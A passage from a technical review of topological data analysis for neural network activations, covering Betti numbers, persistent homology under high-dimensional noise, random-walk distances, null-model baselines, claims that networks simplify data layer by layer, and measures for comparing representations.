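Even with a perfect sample of the right space, Betti numbers omit much of what a network has to work with. For example, two rings linked like those of a chain have the same Betti numbers as two rings lying side by side, β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 2, because each pair has two pieces and two loops.

If the two rings are two classes of input, a plane can divide the separate pair but not the linked pair. If ring A were entirely on one side of a plane, the flat disc it encloses would be on that side too. Ring B passes through that disc, so B would have a point on A's side. The last layer of a typical classifier draws the same kind of flat boundary in more dimensions. An earlier layer can make the linked rings separable by adding a fourth coordinate that is 0 on one ring and 1 on the other. A flat cut at 0.5 then separates them, and the Betti numbers are still two and two. A network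 can therefore make classes separable by a flat boundary without changing their homology.

Barcodes also contain distances, so they may differ where Betti numbers agree. If two rings of radius 1 each pass through the other's centre, then each ring has a point at its centre that is 1 away from every point on the ring. In a dense sample, both loops disappear at t = 1, whereas the loops of two rings far apart would last until t = 1.732. But a single stray point at the centre of each separate ring would also end those loops at t = 1, so the barcode shows that the centres are occupied but doesn't show whether the rings are linked.

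### The cost of computing

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera reviewed the field in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) and called the time and memory needed to compute barcodes probably its most critical drawback. Finding connected pieces takes relatively little computation, because single-linkage clustering needs only time proportional to the square of the number of points and memory proportional to the number of points. Finding loops takes much more, because a cloud of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million possible edges and 11.4 billion possible triangles. Finding voids would also require 11.7 trillion tetrahedra. In the worst case, memory grows with the square of the number of simplices. Specialised software such as Ripser does much better in practice, and stopping the filtration at a maximum distance saves more time and memory but misses whatever happens beyond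 it.

Smaller samples also help. Purvine and colleagues used 50,000 images for their Mapper graphs but computed barcodes on batches of 1,000. Ballester and colleagues observed that most experiments up to 2023 involved older and simpler networks, and urged researchers to study current architectures such as transformers.

Topological data analysis needs many data points, and subsampling reduces their number. A sample of 4,096 points can fill a grid with spacing 0.1 in three dimensions but not in four. The neighbour counts suggest that activations around one GPT-2 token vary in 53 independent ways. If activations varied in that many ways, a grid with two points along each direction would need about nine quadrillion points.

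## When is a loop in the activations real and not noise?

Almost every cloud of points contains some loops. As a check, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), which follows activations during training, reports about 238 loops in a cloud of purely random points with as many points and coordinates as the real data. Analysts therefore look at the length of bars more than their number, and rely on the stability theorem to guarantee that the long ones withstand noise. This works in two or three dimensions but fails in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions that activations have.

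### Noise in every coordinate

Take a circle of radius 1 that lies in a plane inside a space with d coordinates. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to every coordinate of every point. If two points were a distance δ apart before the noise, the average square of their distance afterwards is

δ² + 2σ²d,

as Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, prove. The first term comes from the circle and stays the same however many coordinates there are. The second comes from the noise and grows with every coordinate. Taking square roots gives typical distances:

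| Coordinates | Between close neighbours | Between opposite points | Length of the loop's bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 22.63 | 22.72 | 0.07 |

The last column gives the length the bar would have if every distance took exactly its typical value. Without noise, the loop of a densely sampled circle lasts from almost 0 to 1.73. Real distances scatter around the typical value, by roughly 0.25 to 0.35 in this example. With 4,096 coordinates, this scatter is several times larger than the difference between the typical distance to a neighbour and the typical distance to a point on the far side of the circle.

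Noise damages the loop in different ways in low and high dimensions. In the plane, some points land in the middle of the circle and fill the hole early. In 50 dimensions, hardly any points land there because the space is so much larger, but all the distances between points become similar, so the true loop appears late and cannot be distinguished from the accidental ones.

The stability theorem still holds here, but its bound is too loose to guarantee that the loop survives. In 50 dimensions the noise moves each point by about σ√d = 1.77, so the theorem allows each end of a bar to move by up to 3.54, and the loop's bar was only 1.73 long. The guarantee would require σ to be below about 0.06 in 50 dimensions and below about 0.007 in 4,096.

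The noise in a set of activations comes from everything they encode besides the feature that forms the loop. Measurement error is negligible, because a trained network normally produces the same activation every time it receives the same input. If a language model represents the months as a ring, for example, differences in the topic, length and grammar of the sentences that mention them can each push an activation off the ring.

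### Random walks instead of straight lines

Damrich and colleagues start from the observation that a point's nearest neighbours still carry information about the shape when straight-line distances have become nearly equal. They link each point to its k nearest neighbours, with k usually 15 or 100, and compute new distances from the resulting graph. They then run persistent homology on these distances as before.

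With shortest paths along the links, a single stray link across the circle gives many pairs of points a short cut through the hole. Random walks avoid this by using all the links. A random walk starts at a point, follows one of its links chosen at random, and repeats from the new point.

The diffusion distance between points i and j compares two random walks on the graph, one starting at each point and both lasting t steps (8 or 64 in the experiments). It measures how much the two walks differ in their probabilities of ending at each point of the graph, giving less weight to points with many links. Walks that start in the same well-connected region soon have nearly the same probabilities, while walks that start on opposite sides of a ring do not.

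Effective resistance doesn't require choosing a step count. It is the average number of steps a walker needs to reach j from i and return, divided by twice the number of links in the graph. This equals the electrical resistance between i and j if every link were a one-ohm resistor. In a large graph, it depends almost entirely on how many links i and j each have, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version that subtracts this local part. They prove that the corrected version sums the squared diffusion distances over all walk lengths except the very shortest.

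A stray link changes effective resistance much less than it changes shortest paths. Suppose 1,000 points are spaced evenly on a circle and each is linked to the 50 nearest on either side. The shortest path between two opposite points has 10 links, and one stray link between them cuts it to 1. Their uncorrected effective resistance falls only from about 0.0251 to 0.0245, because current already flows between them through thousands of parallel routes. Similarly, a random walker at either point now has 101 links to choose from and takes the stray one only once in 101 steps on average. Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to a noisy circle in the plane and found that the shortest paths changed severely while the effective resistances did not.

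### What the benchmark found

Damrich and colleagues compared straight-line distance with twelve alternatives on shapes with known holes: a circle, two linked circles, a circle squeezed almost into a figure eight, a sphere and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). They sampled 1,000 points from each shape, placed them in spaces of 2 to 50 dimensions and added noise with σ up to 0.35.

To score a barcode they used the gap between the bars that should be there and the rest. If the shape has m holes and p_m is the m-th longest persistence, the hole detection score is

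s_m = (p_m − p_{m+1}) / p_m.

For a circle, m is 1, so a barcode whose two longest loops have persistence 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one whose two longest loops have equal persistence scores 0. The score is also 0 if no bar's death is at least 1.25 times its birth.

On the circle in 50 dimensions, the score for straight-line distance fell to zero at σ of about 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, straight-line distance found no persistent loop beyond about 30 dimensions. Two distances designed by other researchers to handle noise and outliers didn't help, and shortest-path distance helped only a little. Effective resistance and diffusion distance gave nearly perfect scores up to σ = 0.3. Distances in a two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP visualisation of the data also did very well on the circle, but a two-dimensional map can't contain a void.

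The torus was the exception. Effective resistance did no better there than straight-line distance, and diffusion distance did poorly, but both outperformed straight-line distance again when the sample was denser. The random-walk distances also fail eventually as dimensions are added, although they still work with more than ten times as many dimensions as straight-line distance does. Damrich and colleagues have no proof that the method works in general.

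The next test used six datasets of gene activity in single cells, where the expected number of loops is known from biology. There is usually one, for the cycle of cell division. The malaria dataset, with 1,787 cells and 5,156 genes, should have two, one for the parasite's replication in blood cells and one for its passage between humans and mosquitoes. The standard distance for these data missed them. Effective resistance and diffusion distance found both, with scores above 0.9. Across the six datasets, random-walk distances had the highest scores.

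These scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods work, because Damrich and colleagues report the best settings for each dataset and the score requires knowing the number of holes. They also tried other settings and found that the random-walk distances were not very sensitive to them. Still, the longest bar can belong to the wrong loop. In one test on the noisy circle with σ = 0.3, they used an alternative distance. In 9 of 10 trials, the widest gap in persistence came right after the longest bar, as it should for a single loop. But all nine barcodes looked like noise, and in 8 cases the longest bar belonged to a loop that did not follow the circle. An analyst therefore needs to check which points form the loop. Damrich and colleagues expect their approach to help with the activations of artificial networks, but they did not test it on any.

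### Removing dimensions first

Another response is to remove most of the noise dimensions before analysing the topology. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few directions and discards the rest. Normalised PCA also rescales the remaining directions to have equal variance.

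Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the number of points stays fixed and the number of coordinates grows without limit. Many activation studies are close to this case, because barcodes take so much computation that samples stay near 1,000 points, while a layer may have 4,096 coordinates. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that in a Rips barcode the noisy bars move further and further from the true ones, while the bars for loops and voids stay bounded in length. The Čech complex has better theoretical guarantees but does worse here, because the error in its bars can grow without limit.

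They also prove that after normalised PCA the distance between the noisy and true barcodes stays bounded. But a bounded error can still be larger than the loop, and their proof works by showing that the projected data become close to projected pure noise. They describe the method as mitigating the problem.

Damrich and colleagues raise the practical objection that the method requires the true number of dimensions of the noiseless data, which an analyst of real data seldom knows. In their tests, keeping too many directions left noise in, and keeping too few destroyed the shape. Normalising gave no consistent benefit. PCA matched effective resistance on the plain circle but did worse on the linked circles and the squeezed circle.

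### How long is long enough?

Statisticians have proposed several ways to decide whether the longest bar under the chosen distance is long enough to distinguish from noise. Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, draw a band along the diagonal of the persistence diagram. They count points outside the band as holes of the underlying space and treat the rest as consistent with noise. They set the band's width using the stability theorem, which bounds the error in the barcode by the largest gap between the sample and the space.

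Nobody can measure that gap directly, because the space is unknown. One solution is to draw many smaller subsamples and measure how far the rest of the data lies from each. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that bands built on stability are often conservative, meaning they reject real holes. In the 50-dimensional circle they would reject everything, because a point's nearest neighbour is about 1.9 away and the band would have to be wider than the noiseless loop's whole bar.

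Fasy and colleagues also assume that the data come from a smooth closed manifold with positive reach, and that no part of it is almost empty of data. When these assumptions hold, a loop outside the band is unlikely to be an accident of which points were sampled. The band does not rule out holes that the Rips complex creates, such as the hexagon's false void.

Another resampling technique, cycle matching, recomputes the barcode on new samples and scores each loop by how reliably it reappears. When Damrich and colleagues tried it with straight-line distance on the 50-dimensional circle, the wrong loop scored highest at every noise level they tried above σ = 0.1, so resampling did not make up for a bad distance. With diffusion distance, the true loop always scored highest.

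Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, take a different route. They measure a bar by the ratio of its death to its birth, so that a small loop and an enlarged copy of it count equally. They conjecture that, after a simple rescaling, the ratios of noise bars follow the same distribution whatever process generated the points. For a Rips barcode, this amounts to saying that the logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution. The analyst estimates its average, a, from the barcode itself, and the p-value of a bar is then

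p = exp(−log(death/birth) / a).

When a barcode has 1,000 loops, each test is another chance for a false positive, so the usual significance level of 0.05 is divided by 1,000. A loop then passes if the logarithm of its death-to-birth ratio is at least 9.9 times the average logarithm. If that average is 0.05, the loop's death value must be at least 1.64 times its birth value.

In one experiment, Bobrowski and Skraba cut a strip out of a ring-shaped region, which left no loop. When the strip was narrow, 1,000 points often weren't enough to tell the cut ring from a whole one, and their test wrongly reported a loop. When the strip was wider, a loop with a long bar still appeared, but late enough for the test to reject it. They also re-examined small patches of natural photographs, in which earlier researchers had reported five loops. One of these loops passed the test every time, but another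 often failed because it ran through sparse data with large gaps.

This test is the most convenient, but its basis is experimental. All but two of the clouds that Bobrowski and Skraba tried fitted the conjectured distribution, and those two had unusually even spacing. Most of the clouds had 2 to 5 dimensions and at least 10,000 points. Since distances between random points also become more even in thousands of dimensions, an analyst should check the distribution on random clouds of the right size before trusting the test's p-values on activations.

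*Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) describes a test of whether two groups of barcodes differ. An analyst with 20 barcodes from each of two models can shuffle them between the groups many times and count how often a random split separates them at least as well as the real one. A small p-value is evidence that the models differ in some way that affects the barcodes, such as overall scale, but not that any particular loop is real.

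### Comparing with data that should have no loop

A more direct check is to build artificial clouds that resemble the activations but lack the structure being tested for, and compute their barcodes in the same way. If the longest-lived loop in the activations persists longer than any loop in 99 such clouds, the p-value is 0.01. This check requires no theorem about high dimensions, but its result depends on which properties the artificial clouds share with the data.

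| Comparison cloud | What it keeps | What could still explain a longer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | Number of points and coordinates | Unequal variance, clusters, or the inputs |
| Each coordinate shuffled separately | The values of each neuron | Correlations between neurons, clusters, or the inputs |
| Gaussian cloud with matched covariance | All variances and correlations | Clusters, other non-Gaussian patterns, or the inputs |
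| Untrained network, same inputs | Inputs and architecture | A by-product of training that the model never uses |

The round Gaussian cloud is the easiest baseline to beat, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The participation ratio measures this as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances in independent directions. It equals the number of directions when all variances are equal and falls towards 1 when one dominates. Unequal noise also changes the circle example. If the total noise of the 4,096-dimensional case is concentrated in just ten directions, its standard deviation in each is about 5, five times the circle's radius. Distances then depend mostly on position along those ten directions instead of becoming equal. So do the nearest neighbours, which means random walks wouldn't recover the circle either. The benchmark by Damrich and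 colleagues used only equal noise.

The right threshold may also vary from layer to layer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which is not a topological study, applied the same shuffling procedure at every layer of several models. The shuffled results were more spread out where the participation ratio was lower, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.98. In the dense models, which use all their weights for every token, activations became more unequal with depth. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, showed the opposite trend, though this depended on where in the response the activations were measured.

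Cosine distance has a similar problem when vectors share a large average component, because they then all point in roughly the same direction. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), subtracting the average raised a measure of agreement between models from 0.498 to 0.885.

Which loops a shuffle can test depends on what is shuffled. Shuffling the labels of the inputs leaves the point cloud unchanged, so it can't test a loop in the whole cloud. Shuffling each coordinate separately breaks every correlation between neurons, which makes it easy for real data to look special. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reorders the coordinates separately for each of eight experimental conditions, using the same order for every point in a condition. This keeps all distances within a condition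 and scrambles only how the conditions lie relative to each other. If applied to barcodes, this method would test a ring formed by the eight conditions but not a ring inside one of them.

An example from outside topology shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* compared the six main directions of models from different families and found an overlap of 0.698. Shuffling the words gave only 0.025, which makes the overlap seem very large. But a stricter baseline, which kept the size of each word's shift and randomised only its direction, gave 0.636, leaving only about 9% of the original overlap to explain.

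*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) re-examined claims that clusters of words in language models are hundreds of times better separated than randomly shuffled groups. Gaussian clouds with the same covariance as the activations, but no linguistic structure, reproduced these separations to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. The paper points out that this comparison is strict, since real categories contribute to the covariance that the clouds copy. Loops also contribute to this covariance. A ring of months, for example, adds variance in two directions, which the matched cloud reproduces as a filled blob with no hole.

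Drawing the matched cloud requires an estimate of the covariance, which is incomplete when there are fewer points than coordinates. *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026), which uses an estimated covariance to test Mapper graphs, adds a tiny constant to every variance in one analysis where this happens. A loop longer than those in the matched cloud shows that the activations are not Gaussian, but it does not show that they form a ring, since four tight clusters at the corners of a square also produce a long loop. If the analyst kept only the longest vector from each image, the artificial data must go through the same selection, because this step can turn a disc into a ring.

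Running the same analysis on an untrained network helps show whether a loop comes from training. Photographs of a rotating chair may already form a ring as lists of pixel values, and a network with random weights can preserve that ring in its activations. If the loop appears only after training, the inputs and architecture alone don't account for it. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* used this control for its word categories and found about ten times more category structure after training than before. A loop that appears in both networks is harder to interpret, because training may have preserved a ring that helps with the task.

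There seems to be no published count of how many topological studies of networks run checks like these. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* compared the activations with a random cloud of points, shuffled the order of the training checkpoints, and computed simple statistics, such as total variance and mean distance, on the same activations. In dimension 0, the random cloud had a persistent entropy of about 5.07, which is the value for 159 bars of equal length. The activations of the fine-tuned models had nearly the same entropy, so this measure can't distinguish them from points with no structure. The random cloud was round, with equal variance in every direction, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the loops come from unequal variance.

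## Do networks simplify their data layer by layer?

The best-known claim about topology in deep learning is that a trained classifier simplifies the shape of its data layer by layer. The inputs of one class may start out as many separate pieces with loops and voids, and the layers are said to merge the pieces and close the holes until each class is a single piece with no holes. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) argued for this claim by computing the Betti numbers of a class after every layer of many small networks.

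### Discs, linked rings and nested spheres

They built three artificial datasets with two classes each, so that they knew the correct Betti numbers of the input in advance.

| Dataset | Class A | Class B | Points for training | Points for homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discs in a plane | 9 discs (9 pieces) | The larger disc around them (1 piece, 9 loops) | 7,800 | 2,600 |
| Linked rings | 9 solid rings (9 pieces, 9 loops) | 9 more rings, each linked with one from class A (9 pieces, 9 loops) | 45,000 | 11,250 |
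| Nested spheres | 9 hollow spheres (9 pieces, 9 voids) | A ball inside each sphere and a larger sphere around it (18 pieces, 9 voids) | 37,800 | 9,450 |

The networks were fully connected, so every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. Most had between 4 and 10 layers, with between 15 and 50 neurons in each. Each network used one of three activation functions, the nonlinear step that follows the weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, leaky ReLU multiplies them by 0.2, and tanh squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. Naitzat and colleagues kept only networks that classified every training point correctly and made errors on about 0.01% of new points, and collected at least 30 for each design. They report more than 10,000 experiments, but elsewhere the paper uses this figure for homology computations, and the networks it lists add up to about 1,300.

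Layers stretch and shrink the data, so a distance t that suits the input may be far too large or too small ten layers later. Naitzat and colleagues therefore linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest route, whatever their length. They chose k and t so that the Rips complex of the input had the Betti numbers they had built into the data, and kept both values for every later layer. For the discs, k was 14 and t was 2.5, which joins any two points at most two links apart. Keeping the values fixed saved a great deal of computing, because they needed a full barcode only once per dataset, but choosing them required knowing the input's Betti numbers in advance.

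With this distance, the number of pieces is the same for every t of 1 or more. It equals the number of connected pieces in the neighbour graph, which a program can count without computing homology.

### What happened between input and output

The clearest example is a small network with three neurons in each layer, trained to recognise five discs inside a square. The discs still formed five pieces after layer 2, then four after layers 3 to 5, two after layer 6, and one after layers 7 and 8.

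The larger networks behaved similarly, and networks of the same design had similar curves across training runs. Early layers mostly moved and bent the data, and most of the pieces and holes disappeared in later layers. In shallower networks, the first layers still removed few of them, and the last layers made larger reductions. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest, especially with tanh. Betti numbers fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they occasionally rose from one layer to the next.

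Naitzat and colleagues then trained networks on four real datasets: MNIST handwritten digits, radio signals from stars, measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, and electric currents in faulty motors. These networks had ten layers of ten neurons and reached 95 to 98% accuracy. For MNIST, the task was to tell zeros from all other digits, using images that PCA had reduced to 50 numbers each. The table gives the sum β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for the zeros at two of the three scales the paper reports.

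| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 88 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At scale 1.5 the sum falls sharply. At 2.5 there is little to simplify, and the sum both rises and falls. At 3.5 it is already 1 in the input and stays there, except in the last layer of the tanh network, where it rises to 3. If these scales count links, as they do for the artificial data, the handwritten zeros form a single piece from the start, and the sum of 525 consists almost entirely of small loops and voids. Nobody knows the true topology of handwritten zeros, so the data cannot show which scale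 is right.

The other three datasets gave similar results. With ReLU, for example, the genuine banknotes ended as one piece without holes, while with tanh they ended as two pieces.

### Does the activation function explain it?

Naitzat and colleagues explain the difference between activation functions with the idea of a homeomorphism, a continuous map that has a continuous inverse. A homeomorphism can stretch and bend a shape, but it can't merge pieces or fill holes, so the Betti numbers stay the same. Tanh, applied to each coordinate, is a homeomorphism onto its range, but ReLU is not, because it sends all negative numbers to 0 and can therefore collapse a complicated part of the data to a point. The paper suggests that tanh networks still simplify data because computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of any number above about 9 comes out as exactly 1. Naitzat and colleagues did not vary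 the precision to test this.

Leaky ReLU doesn't fit the explanation that tanh is slow because it is a homeomorphism. Leaky ReLU is also a homeomorphism, since it never sends two different numbers to the same value and its inverse is continuous. It also doesn't flatten out for large numbers, so rounding is much less likely to merge different values. If the explanation were right, leaky ReLU should be at least as slow as tanh. But at scale 1.5, the leaky ReLU network for handwritten zeros reached the minimum of 1 by layer 8, while the tanh network was still at 9 in layer 10.

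The explanation also leaves out the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix before applying the activation function, and a matrix that is not invertible can merge pieces whatever function follows it. A matrix that produces fewer numbers than it takes in is never invertible. All the networks for the artificial data end by reducing a wider layer to two numbers, and those for the digits begin by reducing 50 numbers to ten. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) lists merging pieces and filling holes among the things that both ReLU and tanh networks can do. Lim co-wrote both papers.

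Even if every layer is a homeomorphism, the measured Betti numbers can fall, because they are computed from a finite sample. For example, suppose 11 points are spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1, another 11 are spaced the same way from 2 to 3, and each point is linked to its two nearest neighbours. The resulting graph has two pieces. Every number is then multiplied by 3 and passed through tanh. The point that started at 1 moves to 0.9951, and the closest points in its own group are at 0.9910 and 0.9837. The whole second group now lies between 0.9999 and 1, which is closer than 0.9837, so one of the point's two links goes to the second group and the graph has one piece. This happens because tanh makes the gap between the groups narrower than most of the gaps within the first group. Rounding did not cause the change, since all 22 values are still different.

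A fall in the measured Betti numbers is therefore weak evidence that a layer has changed the topology of the underlying shape. The three activation functions may differ mainly in how quickly they shrink gaps.

### How much does training guarantee?

Part of the result follows from the training criterion. Naitzat and colleagues trained each network until its output was close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other. The points of each class therefore lie almost on top of each other at the output, and by ordinary distance they form a single piece at any reasonable scale. Correct classification alone would not require this, since nine discs can remain separate on the same side of a flat boundary. The result is a little less automatic with the neighbour graph, which ignores the length of links, so a tightly squeezed class can still be in several pieces. But it would be surprising if such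 thorough training had left all nine pieces apart.

The experiments also show how the merging proceeds from layer to layer. Networks of the same design followed similar patterns, with most of the merging in the later layers, though a network could have merged all nine pieces in its first layer or its last. This is informative about the layers in between, but Naitzat and colleagues followed only well-trained networks. Without the same measurements for untrained networks, it's hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from training and how much from passing data through many layers of any kind.

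### A measure that rises with depth

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, reached a different result with almost the same data. They trained 100 ReLU networks, each with 11 layers, on nine discs inside a larger disc, and saved copies of each network at several levels of accuracy between 50% and 100%. They computed the persistence landscape of each layer's activations, called an activation landscape, and measured its complexity by its norm, which combines all the bars. The average norm across the 100 networks did not fall at every layer, and it departed further from a steady fall as the networks became more accurate.

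The two studies measured different things, although Wheeler and colleagues describe their finding as contradicting the 2020 result. Naitzat and colleagues' published curves for this dataset follow the nine discs, which have no holes, so only the number of pieces can change. Wheeler and colleagues followed the loops in the other class, the region with nine holes. They also used straight-line distances, divided by the largest distance in the layer, whereas Naitzat and colleagues measured distance by counting links.

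The norm also treats long bars very differently from short ones. The square of a tent over a bar of length ℓ has an integral of ℓ³/12, and these integrals add up over all the bars, so

‖λ‖² = Σ ℓᵢ³ / 12.

Nine loops of persistence 0.1 have a norm of 0.027, while one loop of persistence 0.3 has a norm of 0.047. A layer that closed eight holes and stretched the ninth to three times its size would therefore reduce β₁ from 9 to 1 but raise the norm by 73%. Dividing by the largest distance also affects the norm. If a layer doubles the distance between the two farthest points but leaves the loops unchanged, every bar becomes half as long and the norm falls by a factor of 2.8, although no hole has closed.

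Wheeler and colleagues found that the landscapes differed between stages of training, with p-values below 0.02. They report no significance test for a rise from one layer to the next, so the evidence for it is the shape of the average curves.

Their second experiment used all ten digits of MNIST and a variant called local homology. They rescaled each layer's activations so that half of them lay at a distance of at least 1 from the origin, and treated that outer half as one point. In the last layers, each digit tended to form an arm pointing away from the origin. Ten arms connecting the origin to a single outer point make nine independent loops, so here more loops mean better separated classes. Each arm can still be one piece without holes, and Naitzat and colleagues claimed only that.

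Neither study supports the strict claim that every layer simplifies the data. Naitzat and colleagues also found increases in topological complexity in the tanh networks and in the digits at scale 2.5.

### Predictive coding networks

A classifier can discard any information it doesn't need for its answer. A predictive coding network is likely to keep more, because each layer must also predict the activations of the layer below. The network adjusts its activations step by step until the prediction errors are small. It can also run in reverse, by fixing the output to one class and searching for an input that fits that class.

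Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, repeated the nine-disc experiment with networks of this kind. They used 12 patterns of layer widths, all with eight hidden layers, and the same three activation functions, though not in every combination. For each combination they tested, they trained 30 networks to at least 99.9% accuracy. They kept k = 14 and t = 2.5, so their counts of pieces are comparable with those from 2020.

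To say when a network simplifies, they calculate the average depth at which pieces disappear. If Δ(ℓ) is the number of pieces lost at layer ℓ, this depth is

Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

The five-disc network of Naitzat and colleagues lost one piece at layer 3, two at layer 6 and one at layer 7, so the average depth at which it lost a piece is (3 + 6 + 6 + 7) / 4 = 5.5.

In every combination of widths and activation function that Shaw and colleagues tested, predictive coding networks simplified their data later than matching ordinary networks. The average difference was 3.6 layers, which is large for a network with eight hidden layers. Since the timing differed even with the same activation function, this is further evidence that the activation function alone does not explain simplification.

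Larger networks simplified later than smaller ones, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 between total width and the average depth of simplification. Every 100 extra neurons was associated with a delay of about 1.8 layers for ReLU and about 0.9 for the other two activation functions. Networks that simplified later also produced more realistic inputs when run in reverse (rank correlation −0.58 between average depth and error). Shaw and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, since merging pieces early would destroy information that the network needs for reconstruction. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't rule out that larger networks simplify later and reconstruct better for separate reasons.

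The average depth cannot show whether simplification is steady, because Shaw and colleagues count a piece as permanently lost once the number of pieces falls, even if the number later rises. A network with 9, 3, 9 and 1 pieces in successive layers therefore gets the same score as one with 9, 3, 3 and 1. However, they do show the average number of pieces at each layer for one design with alternating wide and narrow layers. That number fell steadily and did not rise again in the wide layers.

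They also followed handwritten zeros through a few networks and again found fewer pieces in later layers. They concentrated on scales of 0.2 and 0.3 times the largest distance, because the points were mostly separate at smaller scales and quickly joined up at larger ones. As with the digits in 2020, the trend appears only within a limited range of scales.

### Residual networks and transformers

Most of these experiments used small, fully connected networks. *On characterizing the evolution of embedding space of neural networks* (Suresh, Das and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to several popular deep architectures and real image datasets. It used cubical homology, which builds its complexes from squares and cubes instead of triangles and tetrahedra. The paper reports that here too, a complicated dataset becomes simple as depth increases.

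Modern networks also have components that can untangle data without changing its Betti numbers, so a flat curve doesn't mean the layers have done nothing. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and transformers have attention, which combines information from different tokens. Ren and Lim studied whether these components can unlink two linked rings so that a plane can separate them.

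A plain network with three neurons in every layer provably cannot unlink linked rings if its activation function is monotonic, as ReLU and tanh are. An invertible weight matrix keeps the rings linked, and a non-invertible one makes them collide. The activation function can't unlink them either. If one point has a smaller coordinate than another, a rising function never reverses their order, so all the points can slide in straight lines to their new positions without the rings passing through each other.

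A skip connection removes the obstacle because it can fold space. Adding 2·ReLU(−x) to x gives |x|, which lays the negative half of an axis on top of the positive half. Attention can produce a similar fold. GELU, an activation function common in transformers, can too, because it falls slightly before it rises. A fourth neuron in each layer also removes the obstacle, so the theorem has little relevance to ordinary wide networks.

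The experiments agreed with the theorem. In 30 runs at each depth, plain ReLU networks with three neurons per layer never correctly classified more than 92.8% of points on two thickened rings. Networks with skip connections reached 100% in their best run at every depth from 3 to 8 layers, and GELU networks reached it at some depths.

Ren and Lim also looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after projecting the images to three dimensions. They found links between deer and dogs in ten of eleven runs, but between frogs and ships in only two. In networks without skip connections, the best activation function that allows folding beat the best one that doesn't by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, but by only 0.1 points on frogs and ships. Ren and Lim stress that this is a correlation. The links were also found in the projection and may not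 exist in the full images.

Transformers show little sign of a fall in topological complexity with depth. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) computed Betti curves for several layers at different stages of training and found the same pattern throughout, with many pieces, a few short-lived loops and almost no voids. The large number of pieces means little, because every point cloud starts with one piece per point. But if the early layers have so few loops and voids, there is little for the later layers to remove.

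The evidence that networks simplify their data layer by layer is strongest for small, fully connected classifiers that reach near-perfect accuracy on artificial data with known holes. In those networks, the number of pieces and holes at a fixed scale usually falls to its minimum by the output. Most of the drop happens in the later layers, and the number occasionally rises along the way. For real images, the evidence supports a similar overall fall, but only at some scales. The claim does not hold for measures such as the landscape norm, which give more weight to large holes than to many small ones. Nobody has established it for transformers.

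## Can topology compare layers and models?

Researchers often want to know how similar two sets of activations are, because the answer could show whether two training runs learned the same thing, where in a model fine-tuning made a difference, or which layers change their input so little that they could be removed. They usually run the same inputs through two networks, or record activations for the same inputs at two layers, so that each input has one point in each of two point clouds. The coordinates can't be compared one by one, because neuron 5 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in another, and two layers may have different numbers of neurons.

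### The usual tools

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each cloud such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions the same way and combines the correlations into one score. Procrustes distance rotates one cloud onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gaps between matching points.

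Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the two clouds agree about which inputs are similar. It subtracts the average activation from each cloud and takes the dot product of every pair of activations, which gives one table of numbers per cloud. If the tables are K and L, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the clouds differ only by a rotation and an overall change of size. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is similar but compares tables of distances, often using only how the distances rank.

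These measures disagree even in small cases. If four activations at the corners of a unit square are stretched into a 3-by-1 rectangle, CCA gives a perfect score because invertible linear maps don't change it. CKA gives 0.78, and the best Procrustes fit still leaves each corner a distance of 1 from its counterpart.

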